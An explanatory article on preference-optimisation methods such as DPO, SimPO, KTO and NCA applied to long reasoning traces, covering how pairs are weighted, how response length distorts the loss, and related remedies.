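# Preference optimisation on long reasoning traces, and the assumption that all preference pairs are equally useful

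## Preference pairs, reward and long reasoning traces

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better (the chosen) and which is worse (the rejected). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers first used these methods to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful, and the answers were at most a few paragraphs long. They now also apply them to reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, which can run to thousands of tokens.

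The best-known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the same loss to every preference pair. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is wasteful and possibly harmful for long traces, because at any point in training the model can learn a lot from some pairs and almost nothing from others. Whether this is right depends on how the loss works. The loss is calculated from the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text.

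### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again, until the draw produces a special end token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

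π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Here π is the model (often called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning) and T is the number of tokens. The product shrinks quickly as T grows: for a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each, it is about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens. The same hundred tokens have a log-probability of −10.5, and two thousand tokens at the same probability have a log-probability of −211.

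Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise this sum on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a much smaller set of prompts with good responses. The set contains no bad responses, which matters for reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, on correct solutions to grade-school maths problems. The log-probability of incorrect solutions also rose and stayed close to that of correct ones, presumably because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share most of their wording.

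Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) found a similar result in *PORT* with Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths problems, raised its test accuracy from 54.7% to 55.4%, which is about ten more correct answers on 1,319 questions. Further training on preference pairs raised accuracy to 58.9%.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

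The older way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model against a reward learned from preference judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the best-known early case. OpenAI collected human comparisons between model outputs and used them as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3.

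The procedure starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, against which they later measure how far training has moved the probabilities. They then sample two responses to each prompt and have people pick the better one. From those picks they fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The link between rewards and picks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

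P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The subscripts w and l stand for the winning and losing responses. When their rewards are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 0.73 when the winner's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all the comparisons, which makes the observed choices as likely as possible.

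*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets out two assumptions that come with the formula. The first is that only the difference between rewards counts, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The second is that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. People's preferences are not always transitive. They may prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its tone, and no single score per response can reproduce that cycle.

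With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the model itself generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was fitted on, and a language model that strays too far can collect high rewards for poor text. It also preserves some variety, since without it the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring response every time. The constant β sets its strength. The usual optimiser is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, and the whole arrangement is expensive, with several large models to run and fresh responses to generate throughout training.

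### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to aim for the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation is short, and Lambert works through it line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

Take a single prompt. The objective above is the average, over the model's responses, of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing r/β as log e^(r/β) folds everything into one logarithm:

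minimise the average of log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression under it. The obstacle is that the lower expression does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The quantity to minimise becomes a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible model is

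π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the optimum is the reference model with every response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Nobody can compute this directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

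Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards enters there, both responses answer the same prompt, and the troublesome β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities under two language models. Rafailov and colleagues replace π_opt with the model in training, π_θ, and maximise the likelihood of the labels. For one pair the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(m)

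m = β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Each of the two terms in m is an implicit reward, defined as β times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training normally starts from the reference model, so every margin is initially zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2 (about 0.69). As the margins spread out during training, so do the weights that DPO's gradient gives to the pairs.

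In RLHF, the KL penalty constrains the model throughout training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that in DPO the constraint holds only at the optimum, so nothing actively restrains the model on the way there. They attribute DPO's greater tendency to overfit to this. A larger β still keeps the model closer to the reference model.

In the original paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of text, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, all of which have short outputs. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

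### SimPO, KTO and NCA

Three of the many variants that followed matter most for reasoning, because Wu and colleagues train with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) and compare their results with simple preference optimisation (SimPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and sets a target margin γ by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces pairs with single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and compares each one's implicit reward with a baseline estimated from the batch. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) scores the absolute level of each response's implicit reward, whereas DPO scores only the difference between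 two responses' rewards.

In the table, r_w and r_l are now implicit rewards, and a_w and a_l are average log-probabilities per token.

| Method | Unit of data | Loss | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pair | −log σ(r_w − r_l) | yes |
| SimPO | pair | −log σ(β a_w − β a_l − γ) | no |
| KTO | single response | λ (1 − σ(r − z)) if desirable, λ (1 − σ(z − r)) if undesirable | yes |
| NCA | pair, or several responses with scores | for a pair: −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l) | yes |

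In the KTO row, z is the baseline and λ is a weight that can differ between desirable and undesirable responses. The NCA row deliberately has two opposed terms in r_w. One pushes the chosen response's reward up and the other holds it back, and their balance sets a specific level for that reward. In DPO, by contrast, both rewards can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss.

### Reasoning traces and their length

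A reasoning trace, or long chain of thought, is ordinary generated text, distinguished by its position and purpose. In current reasoning models, special control tokens open and close a thinking block, and the final answer follows. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) splits each completion this way, into a trace and a final response. Preference training usually treats the two parts as one response y, so the log-probability of y is a sum over all the tokens of the trace and the few tokens of the answer.

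The length of a reasoning trace depends a great deal on the model. *TRACE* (2026) gives mean lengths for eight models, ranging from 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens in one experiment and 3,903 in another. For chat answers, Meng and colleagues list eight models with average lengths between 1,388 and 1,919 characters on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions. That is about 350 to 480 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. The tasks differ and the comparison is rough, but QwQ-32B's traces are more than ten times as long as a chat answer, while those of gpt-oss-120b are hardly longer.

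What counts as a long trace also depends on the year. Lahlou and colleagues trained on GSM8K solutions that average 4.57 steps, most of them a single sentence with one calculation. Wu and colleagues allow training sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. Much of the early work on preference training for reasoning used chains about as short as the GSM8K solutions, and its results may not carry over to traces a hundred times longer.

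### Building pairs with a verifier

For chat, a person or another model has to judge which response is better. For mathematics problems with known answers, a verifier (a program or model that checks whether a final answer is correct) can label any number of traces with almost no effort, often just by comparing the final answer and the known answer as strings.

Pang and colleagues used a typical recipe. For each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, they sampled 30 solutions from the model and sorted them into correct and incorrect by comparing their final answers with the dataset's. They then made ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They dropped problems for which the model had produced no incorrect solution. If it had produced no correct one, the dataset's human-written solution could serve as the chosen response. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.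 They trained on these with DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen solutions, sampled again from the improved model, and repeated the process. Over four rounds, accuracy on the test set rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, with nearly all of the gain in the first three.

The traces in a pair need not come from the model being trained, or even from the same source. Wu and colleagues started with 3,000 pairs from the Light-R1 dataset and discarded 1,341 because the question was a repeat or the chosen and rejected traces ended in the same answer. To add more pairs, they took 5,000 solutions from Light-R1's supervised data as chosen responses and had a small reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, attempt the same problems. The 2,475 attempts with a wrong final answer became the rejected responses, bringing the total to 4,134 pairs. The traces in these new pairs differ in origin as well as correctness,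 so a model can learn to tell them apart by style alone.

Lahlou and colleagues create rejected responses without sampling and checking whole solutions. They either replace each digit in a correct step from a GSM8K solution with a random one or have a weaker model write the next step. The gain to 58.9% on Falcon2-11B came from the random digits.

A GSM8K problem that Pang and colleagues quote makes a convenient example. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells in total. The correct answer is 72. Suppose that a model produces these four traces:

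| Trace | Final answer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A. In May she sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24. In total she sold 48 + 24 = 72. | 72 | correct |
| B. In May she sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24. | 24 | incorrect |
| C. In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96. In total she sold 48 + 96 = 144. | 144 | incorrect |
| D. Half of 48 is 24, and 24 more than 48 is 72. | 72 | correct |

Two correct and two incorrect traces allow four pairs. In one of these pairs, A is chosen and B is rejected. With β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities, A scores −14.0 under the reference model and B, which is shorter, scores −11.0. After some training, A has risen to −12.5 and B has fallen to −13.5. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.1 × (−2.5) = −0.25 for B. The margin is therefore 0.40, the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B is 0.60, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. The loss can keep falling as long as the margin grows,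 because the verifier always ranks A above B and that probability reaches 1 only at an infinite margin.

A and B open with the same sentence. The model gives those tokens the same probabilities in both traces, so they cancel out of the margin, and the model learns from this pair only what to do after finding the May figure. When A is paired with C, the error is at C's multiplication sign and comes from a misreading of "half as many". C's second sentence then does correct arithmetic on the wrong number. Both pairs have the same label, and they also have the same loss at the start of training.

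## What it means to treat all preference pairs as equally useful

Wu and colleagues object that SimPO and KTO, like DPO, treat all preference pairs as equally useful. This uniform-utility assumption can mean at least five things. DPO's loss assumes all five, and some other methods drop one or two.

### Five senses of the assumption

One meaning is that every pair has the same weight in the loss. DPO minimises a plain average of −log σ(m) over the dataset. SimPO, NCA and identity preference optimisation (IPO) also take plain averages. IPO is a variant of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. KTO is a partial exception, because its weight λ can differ between desirable and undesirable responses.

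Treating all pairs as equally useful can also mean giving each one the same yes-or-no label, whatever the quality gap. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, object that DPO uses only the order of the two responses, even though the chosen one may be only slightly better or the rejected one may be toxic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice. A verifier's labels are binary from the start. In the Natalia example, traces B and C go wrong in different ways, but both are labelled incorrect. IPO is even more uniform than DPO because, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, it sets the same target margin for every pair. NCA can take graded scores instead, and Amini and colleagues' method, ODPO, subtracts from the margin an offset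 that grows with the quality gap.

The label on a response also applies to all its tokens. DPO lowers the probability of the whole of trace C, including the correct addition after its one mistake. IPO, SimPO, KTO and NCA do the same, but some later variants weight tokens separately.

Developers also usually treat pairs the same throughout training. They make a set number of passes over a fixed dataset, so each pair comes up as often at the end as at the beginning. Wu and colleagues found that the most useful pairs change as the model does, so they designed their selection method, SAGE, to re-score pairs during training.

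Finally, DPO, IPO, KTO and NCA have no term for length. They sum log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, while SimPO takes the average per token.

| Assumption | Methods that make it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has the same weight in the loss | DPO, IPO, SimPO, NCA | KTO, if λ differs between the two classes |
| The label ignores the quality gap | DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO | ODPO; NCA when it has graded scores |
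| All tokens share one verdict | DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO, NCA | token-weighted variants |
| A pair is worth the same throughout training | any method run on a fixed dataset in the usual way | methods that re-score pairs, such as SAGE |
| Length does not matter | DPO, IPO, KTO, NCA | SimPO |

### DPO's gradient weight

Equal weight in the loss does not mean equal effect on the model. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair in DPO is

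∇L_DPO = −β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

The bracket gives the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor 1 − σ(m) scales the step. It equals the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering, so a pair the model ranks wrongly gets a large update and a pair it has already learned gets a small one. The factor is 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.50 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. If their brackets are the same size, the pair at −3 therefore gets an update about twenty times as large as the pair at 3. A pair is saturated when its margin is so large that it yields almost no gradient. Saturated pairs still take as much computation as any other pair, because the software has to run the model forwards and backwards over both responses.

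Rafailov and colleagues tried the method without this factor and found that the language model could degenerate.

Other losses distribute the weight differently. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) classifies methods by the curve that relates a pair's weight to its margin. SimPO has the same S-shaped curve as DPO, IPO's is a straight line and KTO's is bell-shaped. The table gives examples, with IPO's target and KTO's λ both set to 1. KTO has no pairs, so its first column shows how far a desirable response's implicit reward is above the baseline. Values can be compared only within a column.

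| Margin | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −4 | 0.05 |

IPO's weight turns negative above the target, which pulls the margin back down. KTO largely ignores responses that are far on the wrong side. DPO's weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so its margins keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. Xu and colleagues' result for this growth assumes clean labels. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, they calculate that the margin settles at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, where the many small updates from correct labels balance the few large updates from flipped ones. With a reliable verifier, there are no flipped labels to stop the margin from growing.

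DPO gives every pair a weight of exactly 0.5 at the first step of training, because every margin is still zero. The updates can still differ in size and direction, because the bracketed term depends on the text. SimPO has no reference model, so its weights already differ at this step.

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider it a waste of data to start every pair with the same weight. They train a model once with DPO or SimPO, then retrain the initial model with DPO, using the first run's result as the reference. This raised win rates on chat benchmarks by about 2.5 percentage points on average. If the first run also used DPO with the same β, a pair's weight at the start of the second run is σ(m), where m is the margin it reached in the first. A pair that ended at 3 now starts with a weight of 0.95, and one that ended at −3 starts with 0.05. At the end of the first run, DPO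 would have weighted them the other way round, at 0.05 and 0.95. The gains suggest that favouring the pairs that are hardest for a model is not always wise.

### Progress relative to the reference model

The margin measures how far the model has moved from its reference. It does not tell us which response the model now finds more probable. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, separate the two by writing

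m = β (Δ_θ − Δ_ref)

where Δ_θ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model. When Δ_ref is negative, the reference prefers the wrong response. DPO then starts to reduce the pair's weight as soon as the model is less wrong than the reference, even if it is still wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

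Their example has β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1. The margin is 2, so the weight has fallen to 0.119, yet the model still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, which would give this pair a weight of 0.73. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B with otherwise identical settings, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8%. A better reference model would not remove the problem, since even one already trained with SimPO gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of the training pairs.

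The size of the effect depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the weight in the example is 0.45, just below its starting value. Yuan and colleagues ran their comparison at β = 0.01, where Δ_θ must exceed Δ_ref by 200 before the weight falls to 0.12. Differences that large are more plausible for responses with thousands of tokens than for short ones, so the objection may be stronger for reasoning traces. However, Yuan and colleagues trained on chat data with sequences of at most 2,048 tokens.

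Earlier work found that DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often openly available preference-tuned models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On common datasets, most did so less than 60% of the time. When they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly when the validation loss was lowest.

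Some of this is inherent in the objective. If a fraction α of raters prefer the chosen response, a perfectly optimised model satisfies

π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

Suppose β is 1, three-quarters of raters prefer the chosen response, and the reference model gives the rejected one 20 times the probability. The last factor is then 3, so the ideal model still gives the rejected response almost 7 times the probability of the chosen one. With a verifier, α is 1 and the factor is infinite, so the ideal model would rank every pair correctly. Any wrong rankings that remain occur because real training stops far short of the optimum.

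It is less clear that a wrong ranking matters. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, and in the Natalia example the reference model gives B, the trace that stops early, a higher probability than A. A model can answer most problems correctly while giving any particular long, correct trace a lower probability than some short, wrong one, as long as correct traces together are more probable than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

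HyPO also relies on the labels being correct. If the reference model favours the rejected response because the pair is mislabelled, DPO weakens its updates towards the wrong label but HyPO does not, a risk that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the hardest pairs should count most

DPO gives the most weight to pairs with negative margins. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it should by multiplying DPO's loss by a factor that depends on p = σ(m), the model's current confidence in the correct order. A factor of 1 − p, which shifts weight further towards misranked pairs, did worse than DPO. A factor of p^0.05, which shifts weight slightly towards correctly ranked pairs, did better. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B.

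HyPO and FocalPO weight wrong pairs in opposite ways, but they also define a wrong pair differently. In HyPO, Yuan and colleagues add weight when the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. In FocalPO, Liu and colleagues remove weight when the margin is negative, which means the model has shifted toward the rejected response relative to its reference. The pair in Yuan and colleagues' example has a margin of 2, so FocalPO would leave its loss almost unchanged.

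Wu and colleagues measure a pair's value by its gradient utility, which is highest when the model is confidently wrong, but Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of such pairs. Differences in the data may explain part of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained on chat responses ranked by other models, where a pair that the model persistently gets backwards may well have a bad label. Wu and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers.

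### The argument against uniform treatment

Wu and colleagues do not set out their case as a list, but it needs five premises:

1. Preference pairs differ in how much they can teach the model.
2. Long reasoning traces make those differences larger.
3. The loss does not already correct for them.
4. Developers can measure a pair's value cheaply enough to use the measurement during training.
5. Acting on that measurement works better than simpler remedies, such as training on all the data or changing the loss.

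It is hard to dispute that preference pairs differ, since DPO's gradient depends on those differences. There is much less evidence so far for the claim about long traces. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs whose ranking is hardest for DPO to correct are substantially longer than the easy ones, but these were dialogue responses, and the longer pairs may have been harder for other reasons. Wu and colleagues argue that unstable updates can disrupt a chain of many steps, but they train only on long mathematical traces, so their results cannot show that short answers behave differently.

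DPO does not give every pair the same update, so the premise about the loss can only be true if it means that DPO's correction is too weak or in the wrong direction. Experiments with HyPO, FocalPO and Pre-DPO give some support to that version. All three methods keep every pair and change only the pairs' weights, so their success does not support discarding data. The case for selecting pairs depends on the last two premises, that a score that takes little compute can identify the useful pairs, and that training on those pairs beats training on all pairs with a better loss.

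### The case for uniform treatment

Treating all pairs equally is simple because it requires no scoring model, threshold or re-scoring schedule, each of which would need tuning. It also has a statistical justification. DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, which counts each observation once, and a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset.

Selecting pairs introduces bias, which can be serious when the selection score depends on the label. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong, and that a good model confidently disagrees with all of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. If a rule selects the pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label, just over half of the selected labels would be wrong. Verifiers mislabel fewer pairs than human raters, but a verifier that compares answers as strings can still reject a correct answer in an unexpected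 format.

Extra information about pairs can also become less useful as datasets grow. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model trained with a loss that used a larger margin when annotators preferred one response more strongly, which made the model more accurate on clearly separated pairs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with more data. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses, so it did not consider every pair worth training on.

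Discarding pairs also reduces diversity. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on a random subset gave lower average accuracy than training on all the pairs for each of the four models they tested. A selection method has to make up that loss before it can improve on training with the full set.

The most direct evidence for treating all pairs as equally useful is in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They used online DPO, in which the model generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels some of the pairs. They compared choosing those pairs at random with active selection, which picks the prompts where the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection did not consistently raise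 win rates and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. Active selection did help when training was fragile. With one judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 percentage points on general benchmarks under random selection, with large differences between runs, and practically nothing under active selection.

These results are evidence against one selection rule more than against selection in general. The rule chooses pairs before the judge labels them, so it cannot separate saturated pairs from confident errors. Both have a large difference in implicit reward, and only the label shows whether the model has the order right. In a fixed dataset, the pairs are already labelled, so a selection rule can use the labels. Oh and colleagues also drew every pair from the current model's own responses, which they think makes even a random sample informative, and they did not test long-form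 reasoning.

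## How response length changes the DPO loss

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, DPO's implicit reward is a sum as well:

r(x, y) = β × Σ_t log [π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Each token adds a small positive or negative amount to the sum, and a long trace has far more tokens than a chat answer.

### Why long pairs saturate early

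Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.01 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.01. This changes each probability by about 1%, for instance from 0.900 to 0.909. For two answers of 100 tokens, the log-ratios are +1 and −1, so the margin is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For two traces of 10,000 tokens, the log-ratios are +100 and −100, so the margin is 20. DPO's gradient weight, 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin, is 0.45 for the short pair and about two billionths for the long one. The long pair is saturated, although the model has changed by the same amount per token on both pairs.

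The long pair reaches a margin of 3, where its weight is 0.05, after a change of 0.0015 per token, while the short pair needs a change of 0.15 per token to reach the same margin.

At the first step of training, by contrast, the long pair produces the larger update. Both pairs have a weight of 0.5, but the long pair's gradient sums 20,000 token gradients and the short pair's only 200. The long pair's update would be about ten times as large if the token gradients were unrelated to one another, and a hundred times as large if they all pointed the same way. In a dataset of mixed lengths, the longest pairs will therefore tend to dominate the early updates and then contribute little to later ones.

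In practice, changes in log-probability vary more across tokens than in this example. A token with a probability of 0.999 cannot gain 0.01 in log-probability, because it is already within about 0.001 of the maximum. If training changes only a few decisive tokens, the margin depends on those tokens and hardly on length. If the changes are random in sign, their sum grows with the square root of length. The margin grows in proportion to length only when training shifts the log-probabilities of most tokens in the same direction, as it might when it changes the model's general style.

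Length affects KTO and NCA in the same way as DPO. The two opposed terms in NCA's loss balance when the chosen response's reward is log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, a 10,000-token trace reaches that reward when its log-probability rises by an average of 0.0007 per token, while a 100-token answer needs 0.07. This matters for Wu and colleagues' case because they train with NCA on long traces.

Lowering β shrinks both margins by the same factor, so the long pair's margin remains 100 times the short pair's. At β = 0.001, the long pair has a margin of 0.2 and the short pair has a margin of 0.002.

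### When one trace is longer than the other

Now suppose that the log-probability of every token in both responses drops by 0.01, and that the chosen trace has 4,000 tokens and the rejected one 12,000. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−40) = −4 and 0.1 × (−120) = −12, so the margin is 8 and the weight falls to 0.0003. DPO then nearly ignores this pair, although both traces have become less probable and the model has learned nothing about their quality. If the chosen trace were longer by the same amount, the same drop per token would give a margin of −8, and a rise of 0.01 per token would give +8. *SteadyThought* (2026), which applies preference training to separate thoughts within a trace, identifies this sensitivity to length differences as a weakness of DPO.

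Rejected traces may well be the longer ones when a verifier assigns the labels. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 maths problems and ranked them by length. Their 7-billion-parameter model was about equally accurate across the ten shortest solutions and less accurate beyond them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy started to fall at about the seventh. They do not think that length causes the errors, because a model that finds a problem hard tries more approaches and is also more often wrong. Length still helps to predict the label, so a model can learn it in place of correctness.

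The length of the training traces can also affect whether a model finishes its answer. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, trained small models with DPO on correct traces of different lengths, each paired with an incorrect one. They counted ineffective outputs, such as those that repeat themselves and never reach an answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 28.4% of outputs were ineffective after training on the longest correct traces and 16.2% after training on the shortest. On the harder AIME problems the order was reversed, with 51.7% for the longest and 60.0% for the shortest. They saw no such effect in preliminary experiments with supervised fine-tuning, so they recommend the longest traces for that stage and the shortest for DPO. The AIME result suggests that the advice for DPO may not hold for hard problems.

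### Dividing by length

Length-normalised DPO averages over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where |y| is the length in tokens. If every token of both responses loses 0.01, both rewards now fall by the same amount, and the 4,000-token and 12,000-token traces have a margin of zero. The pair of 100-token answers and the pair of 10,000-token traces also have equal margins. At β = 0.1 these are only 0.002, so a length-normalised loss needs a much larger β. With β = 10, both are 0.2.

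When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the models wrote long, repetitive text. Their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a base version of Mistral-7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the instruction-tuned version. DPO would probably gain less from the division, because its reference model already removes part of the length effect. A long response has a low log-probability under both the trained model and the reference model, and most of this cancels in the ratio. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

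Dividing by response length turns the term β log Z(x) from DPO's derivation into β log Z(x) / |y|, which cancels only if the two responses are equally long. Length-normalised DPO therefore no longer targets the optimum of the RLHF objective.

The division also makes a token count for less in a longer response. In the pair with 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, each rejected token has a third of the weight of each chosen token. If the rejected trace contains one wrong step, that step has less influence on training than the same step would have in a shorter trace. (GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, has a length bias for a similar reason.)

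SimPO uses no reference model, which cuts its running time by about 20% and its memory use by about 10%, but also means that no term in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data instead. They saw no collapse, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse.

### Penalising length

An older remedy keeps DPO's reward and adds a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated DPO's derivation. For one pair the loss becomes

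−log σ(m + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

The extra term is negative when the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, which increases the pair's weight, and positive when it is longer, which reduces the weight. It works like the offset in ODPO but uses the difference in length instead of the quality gap.

Park and colleagues tested the penalty on Pythia-2.8B with data whose responses averaged about 36 tokens for summaries and 78 for dialogue. Standard DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, they could use a smaller β and still keep answers as short as standard DPO's at β = 0.5. Compared with those standard DPO models, GPT-4-judged win rates improved by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

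Long traces need a much smaller α. With α = 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used for dialogue, a difference of 8,000 tokens contributes −80, and the pair keeps most of its weight until the margin reaches about 80. With α = 0.001, the penalty contributes −8 and offsets the false margin of 8 in the example. This works only while the loss per token is 0.01; if that loss doubles, the margin is 16 and the penalty offsets half of it. The penalty also favours short answers to every problem, including problems that need a long derivation.

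### Training on equal-length prefixes

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the data but not the loss. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They designed it to improve the openings of responses, because DPO gives early tokens no more weight than later ones, even though an early mistake affects everything after it.

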